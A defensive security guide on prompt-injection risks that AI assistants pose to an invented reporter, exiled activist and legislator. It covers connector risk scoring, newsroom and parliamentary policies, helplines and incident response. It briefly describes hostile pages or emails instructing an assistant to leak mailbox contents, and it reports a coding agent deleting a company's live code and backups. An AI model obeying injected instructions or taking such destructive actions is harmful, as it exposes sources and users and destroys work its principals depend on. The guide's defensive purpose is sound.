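The same assistant can be a reasonable convenience for one at-risk user and a danger to another. The three invented people below are an investigative reporter with confidential sources, an exiled activist who relies on volunteers and a personal phone, and a legislator whose staff share an office account.

| | Reporter | Exiled activist | Legislator |
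|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Sources' names, drafts, interview transcripts | Volunteers' names, relatives' safety, travel plans | Constituents' case files, draft laws, negotiating positions |
| Likely attackers | A ministry under investigation, or a contractor it hires | The home government and its contractors | Foreign espionage services and contractors |
| What the assistant can read | Work mail, calendar, cloud files, the web | Personal mail, photos and notifications on one phone | A shared mailbox, calendar and document store |
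| What it can do | Send mail, change events, share files, visit websites | Translate, draft replies, open apps | Draft and send replies, schedule meetings |
| Main protections | No mailbox connector; source material kept offline | Translation without connectors; a separate account for the assistant | Individual logins; approved tools that cannot search mail |
| Remaining risk | False summaries; phishing and spyware | Attacks on relatives and volunteers | False summaries; staff using unapproved tools |

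### The reporter, one connector at a time

The reporter covers defense contracts for a newspaper with a small technical staff. Her sources now use Signal, but several first wrote to her work email, so their names are still in her mailbox. A contractor is a realistic attacker. In April 2026, Access Now's *Digital Security* page announced an investigation into a hack-for-hire phishing campaign against two prominent Egyptian journalists and government critics. One was Ahmed Eltantawy, whose phone had earlier been targeted with Predator spyware.

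She gives each connector two ratings from 1 to 5. Likelihood is the chance that an injection through that connector succeeds within a year, from 1 if success would surprise a specialist to 5 if it would surprise nobody. Harm is the worst realistic result, from a nuisance at 1 to someone's imprisonment or injury at 5. She multiplies the two ratings and decides in advance to disconnect any connector that still scores 8 or more with protections in place. The scores are illustrative, because nobody has published the data needed to calculate real ones.

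| Connector | Score before | Protections | Score after | Decision | If one rating changes by a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 3 × 5 = 15 | No sending, no automatic tasks, approval for every action | 2 × 5 = 10 | Disconnect | 5 to 15; she would keep it if likelihood fell to 1 |
| Calendar | 3 × 4 = 12 | Invitations appear only after she responds; source meetings stay off it | 2 × 2 = 4 | Keep | 2 to 6; same decision |
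| Cloud files | 2 × 5 = 10 | Only a folder of published stories and public records | 1 × 3 = 3 | Keep | 2 to 6; same decision |
| Web browsing | 4 × 4 = 16 | Stored pages only, with no accounts signed in | 3 × 2 = 6 | Keep | 3 to 9; she would disconnect it if either rating rose |

The mailbox starts with a likelihood rating of 3 because anyone can write to her, though there are no publicly confirmed victims of such an attack. Protections make theft less likely, but the harm rating stays at 5 because the mailbox still contains the sources' names. Cloud files keep a harm rating of 3 even when the folder holds only public material, because a false summary of a public record could put an error into print.

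A one-point change in the score would alter her decisions about the mailbox and the web, but not those about the calendar and files. Nobody can reliably tell a likelihood of 1 from a likelihood of 2 on current evidence, so the score cannot settle whether to connect the mailbox. She should disconnect it, because keeping it connected may expose a source who never agreed to the risk, and she could not undo that, whereas disconnecting it unnecessarily would only mean spending more time reading mail. She can keep limited web browsing, because a mistake there would do her little harm as long as the mailbox stays disconnected.

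She also turns off assistant memory, which the table leaves out because it is not a connector. Phishing and phone spyware remain a risk.

### How the scores can mislead

Scoring each connector separately misses the risk of combining them. The web's harm rating of 2 is based on the assistant having no access to her mail. If she reconnected the mailbox, a hostile page could instruct the assistant to leak secrets from it. The harm from web browsing would rise to 5 and its score to 15, even if she browsed exactly as before. She therefore has to rescore the whole setup whenever she adds a connector.

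Multiplying the ratings also treats them as quantities, when they are only ranks. If each extra point of likelihood meant ten times the chance, and each extra point of harm meant ten times the damage, expected harm would be proportional to 10^(*L* + *H*), where *L* and *H* are the two ratings. The ratings should then be added. A connector rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for harm scores 5 when multiplied, below one rated 2 and 3, which scores 6, but under this assumption the first connector's expected harm is ten times as high. Multiplying can therefore underrate rare disasters, which are a large part of what at-risk users worry about.

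Finally, people can easily adjust the ratings to get the answer they want. A reporter who likes email summaries can convince herself that the likelihood is 1. Choosing the cutoff before rating helps, as does asking a colleague to score the connectors separately. A two-point disagreement is worth discussing, because one of them may know something the other doesn't.

### What a newsroom policy should cover

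Individual choices offer limited protection if the newspaper turns on AI features for everyone. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* advises newsrooms to identify the AI tools they already use, including those built into other products. A newsroom's policy should then state what information staff may not put into each category of tool. Likely examples include home addresses, passwords and recordings of sources.

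The policy can also make exceptions. A newsroom might ban online transcription of confidential interviews but allow Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, on a reporter's own computer. Martin Shelton's *The S in LLM stands for security*, from Freedom of the Press Foundation, makes a good case for such compromises. Shelton does not want to go back to spending four hours transcribing a one-hour interview, but may process sensitive conversations offline.

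Rules about what staff put into an assistant are not enough to protect against prompt injection. A reporter could obey a ban on uploading confidential documents and still connect a mailbox full of them, which the assistant would search by itself. The policy also needs to cover which accounts staff may connect and what an assistant may do after reading text from strangers.

It should also let staff refuse to use AI. Freedom of the Press Foundation regularly hears of organizations, including some in journalism, whose leaders urge colleagues to use it. Refusing may take some technical knowledge. The Press Freedom Defense Fund's workshop *Safeguarding Journalism in the AI Era* (2025) offered to teach newsrooms how to find and disable AI features in products such as Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Zoom.

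The policy should cover backups because an assistant that can change files can also destroy them. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* describes how a coding agent deleted a car-rental software company's live code and backups in nine seconds, leaving only one three-month-old backup. No attacker was involved, but an injection that hijacked an agent with the same permissions could do similar damage. The reporter should keep a copy of her notes where no assistant can reach it.

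Access Now has a stricter rule for its own helpline. Its director, Mohammed Al-Maskati, told Kriesel in *Digital security for dangerous times* that staff may use AI to summarize a published article but not to summarize or translate a private request for help. The rule is easy to remember under pressure, and it would suit many newsrooms' dealings with sources.

### The exiled activist

The activist organizes volunteers from abroad, and his family still lives in the country he left. He uses one phone for everything. The reporter's scoring method would work for him, but his circumstances change what he can do with the results.

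The activist's attackers may target other people to reach or punish him. *New Windows malware targets Azerbaijani civil society* (Barrueto, Bennani and colleagues, 2026) describes phishing that delivered malware to relatives and colleagues of imprisoned dissidents. His threat model therefore has to include his sister's laptop and his volunteers' accounts, which he does not control. Limiting an automatic task to known senders, one of the usual protections, helps less if an attacker can take over a volunteer's account and write from a familiar address.

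Keeping less information about other people will help more than changing another setting on his phone. He can leave relatives' addresses out of shared documents and refer to volunteers by initials. He can also ask volunteers not to connect assistants to accounts that hold the group's files, though he has no way to check whether they do.

A second phone would let him separate the assistant from his contacts, but unlike a newspaper, he may not be able to afford one. Grants are not always available. A report to the UN Human Rights Council (2026) describes funding cuts and laws that prohibit foreign funding for human rights defenders or tax it heavily.

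He should start with the free protections. He can disconnect his mail, turn off memory and turn on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. He can also open a separate account for the assistant, with no contacts in it. If he uses a computer, Freedom of the Press Foundation suggests keeping Chrome's agent features in a separate browser profile. This keeps the agent away from accounts he has signed in to in his other profile, but spyware on the device could still read both.

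His phone may limit his choices. Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that users can turn off Apple Intelligence, Apple's built-in AI, fairly easily, but that removing Gemini from an Android phone is much harder. Someone using a secondhand or donated phone has to work with the settings it has.

### Translation, accessibility and the advice to avoid agents

Freedom of the Press Foundation advises journalists not to use AI agents on any device or network that accesses, shares or stores highly sensitive information. It says people at lower risk can choose a product that follows industry best practices and explains its defenses. This is sound advice for the reporter, who would lose some convenience, but it is harder to apply to people who need an assistant to read a message or operate a phone.

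Translation is the easier case because it requires only the text of one message. The activist can paste the message into an assistant that has no connectors, or use an offline translation program, which also avoids sending the message to an AI company. With either option, a hostile instruction in the message could distort the translation but could not reach his mailbox. Both options are consistent with the advice because neither requires software that can act on his behalf.

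For a message that could affect someone's safety, he should get a second translation from another program or a person he trusts. But a volunteer who translates all his mail learns everyone's name, and a government could threaten that volunteer's family, so offline software may be the better choice for some messages.

Accessibility is a harder case. A conventional screen reader speaks the text on a screen without treating any of it as an instruction, so a blind reporter can read email without a language model. But some websites and documents lack the labels that screen readers need, and an assistant that describes images or fills in forms may be the only way to use them independently. Someone who cannot use their hands may want an agent to operate the whole device. In these cases the assistant has to work where the sensitive material is, and a strict ban on assistants could force people to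 share confidential work with a colleague or give up the work.

Running the model on the user's own device keeps material from the AI company, but a local model can still follow an injection, and the software around it may still be able to send data out. Limiting what the assistant can do is more useful. For example, it could describe everything on the screen but be unable to send a message, share a file or open a link.

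Approval requests also need a separate route to the user. A blind reporter should hear them from the device's ordinary screen reader, not from the assistant making the request.

If a product cannot separate describing from acting, the next best option is a second device with no source material on it, and an employer should pay for it. Even then, the advice about networks may be impossible to follow in a shared apartment, though using mobile data for the second device would help. Freedom of the Press Foundation's rule is a good default, but people who depend on assistants need advice about which powers to remove from them as well as when not to use one.

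### The legislator and her shared account

The legislator's office has to read messages from strangers because answering constituents is part of its job. Those messages may include immigration papers or medical records. Her staff share one login for the mailbox and the assistant, so a mistake by the newest intern can affect everyone.

A shared login makes several protections weaker:

- A false memory saved during one person's conversation can influence the answers everyone else gets.
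- One staff member may approve an action without knowing whether a colleague asked for it.
- An unfamiliar device on the account may look like someone's new phone.
- Logs show what the account did but not which person was using it.
- Former staff may still know the password.

Separate accounts solve most of these problems. Each person can open the shared mailbox with their own login, and the office can remove that access when they leave. Only staff who handle a given type of case should be able to open its files, which also limits what an injection can reach.

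False summaries remain a risk for the legislator, as for the reporter. Ordinary AI errors already take a lot of work to correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, reports that a member of the European Parliament received wrong legal advice from an AI tool, and the parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. A deliberate falsehood on a less technical subject might never be checked that closely. Her staff should read the original document before she votes or speaks on it.

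### What official rules allow

The US Senate has approved Copilot Chat, Gemini and ChatGPT Enterprise for staff to use with its data, according to the memo in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. Copilot Chat works only with what a user puts into a prompt and does not search email, shared folders or other Senate resources by itself.

That restriction protects against prompt injection more than the memo's assurances about secure government servers do. A hostile email in the office's inbox has no effect on Copilot Chat unless someone pastes it in, and even then the assistant cannot search the rest of the mailbox. The memo does not describe a similar limit for Gemini or ChatGPT, so staff should not assume they have one.

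The Senate will soon face harder choices. In April 2026 its sergeant at arms testified that more than 40 reviews of other AI tools were under way (Hemingway (2026), in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*). In the next fiscal year her office also plans to review models that run on the Senate's own premises and agents that carry out tasks. An agent that books travel, for example, needs access and powers that Copilot Chat currently lacks.

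Outsiders cannot easily judge these rules. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports that neither the Senate's AI policy nor its system for rating tools is public, and that individual offices can have their own policies. An office writing its own can start from the *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy*, which includes prohibited uses and a staff agreement.

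The House of Representatives has had its own AI policy since 2024. A speaker at a hearing said that 150 members' offices had Copilot licenses and that every House office could get them from January (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If these licenses let Copilot search mail and files, House staff may be more exposed than Senate staff who use only Copilot Chat.

The European Parliament went further in one respect in February 2026, when it turned off built-in AI features on official devices, as Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* reports. Its technical staff worried that features such as email summaries sent data to outside servers, and they could not yet tell how much data was being sent. They did not cite prompt injection, but the decision also removed assistants that could have read a hostile message on those devices.

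People at the European Parliament already relied on AI by then. In July, *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) put daily users at about 2,100, or roughly 20 percent of staff. The parliament is building its own platform for sensitive work and will keep commercial assistants available for other work. Running the platform on its own systems gives the parliament more control over where data goes, but the models can still follow instructions in a constituent's letter.

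Its new guidelines will tell people never to put sensitive files into a public tool and to check all AI-assisted work. Staff already have to label such work, but members do not, and binding them may require a change to the parliament's rules of procedure. Members may therefore have the fewest obligations even though they hold the most valuable information.

Bans can also lead people to hide their AI use. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) cites preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide association of parliaments, in which 88 percent of parliaments report using AI. At a meeting, parliamentary officials discussed members and staff who use unapproved tools, and took this as a sign that the official tools do not meet those users' needs. An office that bans mail assistants should therefore offer another way to get through the mail.

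### How much help is available

The legislator can go to her parliament's security staff, and the reporter to her newspaper or Freedom of the Press Foundation. The activist may have only a helpline, such as Access Now's Digital Security Helpline, which is open 24 hours a day and serves activists, journalists and other members of civil society worldwide. Apple refers people who receive its spyware warnings to Access Now.

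Al-Maskati told Kriesel that the helpline has 25 people. During protests in one country, it received about 50,000 requests after people there shared a message template for contacting it. US funding cuts then closed at least six other help desks, some of which passed their remaining cases to Access Now. Access Now takes no US government money, but some of its funders have had to spread their grants more thinly, and it has frozen hiring.

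Demand for help can also jump without notice. In August 2026 Apple sent spyware warnings to customers in 110 countries, according to Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026). Access Now and the security company iVerify both saw a spike in requests, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple mass-alerts users to mercenary spyware*. National services are also busy. A helpline serving Pakistan received more than 3,000 complaints in 2025, or about eight a day, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *April 2026* (2026) newsletter.

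Access Now also has to check who is asking, because some people who ask for help are really trying to get into someone else's account. The check could delay emergency help for a new contact, so the activist should get in touch before anything goes wrong, perhaps through an organization Access Now already knows. Tailored preventive advice can take six or seven months, and he should not wait for it before disconnecting his mail.

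Language is another obstacle. Access Now's staff speak more than 10 languages between them. When none of them speaks the caller's language, they look for another language in common or refer the case to a regional group, but the recent closures have left fewer groups to ask. The activist should choose an interpreter in advance, someone he would trust with the details of an attack.

Officials may have less access to independent help. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) warns that its Security Lab may be unable to answer requests that do not clearly come from civil society. A legislator who suspects her own government may be a low priority for independent experts, and she may not trust her parliament's technical staff. She needs an outside forensic contact whom the parliament has approved in advance but does not control.

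Freelance reporters may lack a newsroom's administrator and detailed logs. The activist needs money for equipment as much as technical advice, and he may also need emotional support. Access Now's helpline and a group called Vita Activa now offer digital security and mental health support together (Barrueto, 2026, *New partnership combines digital safety and mental health support*).

### What to do after a suspected attack

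An assistant that mentions a request nobody made, refers to an unfamiliar memory or proposes sending data to a stranger may have followed injected instructions or made an ordinary mistake. The first steps are the same in both cases, and most take only a few minutes.

1. **Stop using the connection.** Disconnect the affected account in the assistant's settings and pause any automatic tasks. If nothing seems to be happening at that moment, take a screenshot of the settings first. Do not ask the assistant to investigate, because it could read the hostile text again, and its explanation may be wrong.

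2. **Preserve the records.** Keep the suspicious message, chat and memory entries, and write down what you had asked the assistant to do and when. An administrator should save the connector logs before they expire. Do not forward the suspicious message to colleagues, since their assistants might read it. Tell the helpline what you have and ask how to send it.

3. **Contact a trusted helpline from another device.** Use one that is not signed in to the affected account, such as a colleague's phone. The reporter can contact Freedom of the Press Foundation, the activist Access Now or a local group, and the legislator her parliament's security staff or her outside contact. If spyware is also possible, ask before restarting or resetting the phone. Al-Maskati recommends restarting a phone at least twice a day because this can remove some spyware, but once an investigation begins, a restart might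 also destroy evidence.

4. **Review memory and access.** After saving copies, delete memory entries and scheduled tasks you do not recognize. Check the account's signed-in devices, app-specific passwords, mail-forwarding rules and connected apps. Change the password from a device you trust, but remember that a new password does not remove a false memory. In a shared office, ask every user before deciding that an entry is harmless.

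5. **Warn the people who may be exposed.** List the messages and files the assistant could reach, starting with those that could put someone in danger. Tell those people what the attacker may have seen and how sure you are. Citizen Lab recommends that relatives and collaborators of people who receive Apple's warnings also have their devices checked for spyware, and the same precaution makes sense if the investigation finds spyware here.

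The activist needs to take particular care with the last step, because a warning from an exile could endanger a relative whose phone the government monitors. He should agree with his family beforehand on a safe channel and a harmless-sounding message. The reporter should likewise avoid sending a source's name through the account she no longer trusts.

Even if the assistant seems normal again, each of them should find out what it read and whether the company has fixed the flaw before reconnecting the account. If nobody can answer those questions, the reporter and the activist should leave their mailboxes disconnected, and the legislator's office should go back to a tool that sees only what staff paste into it.
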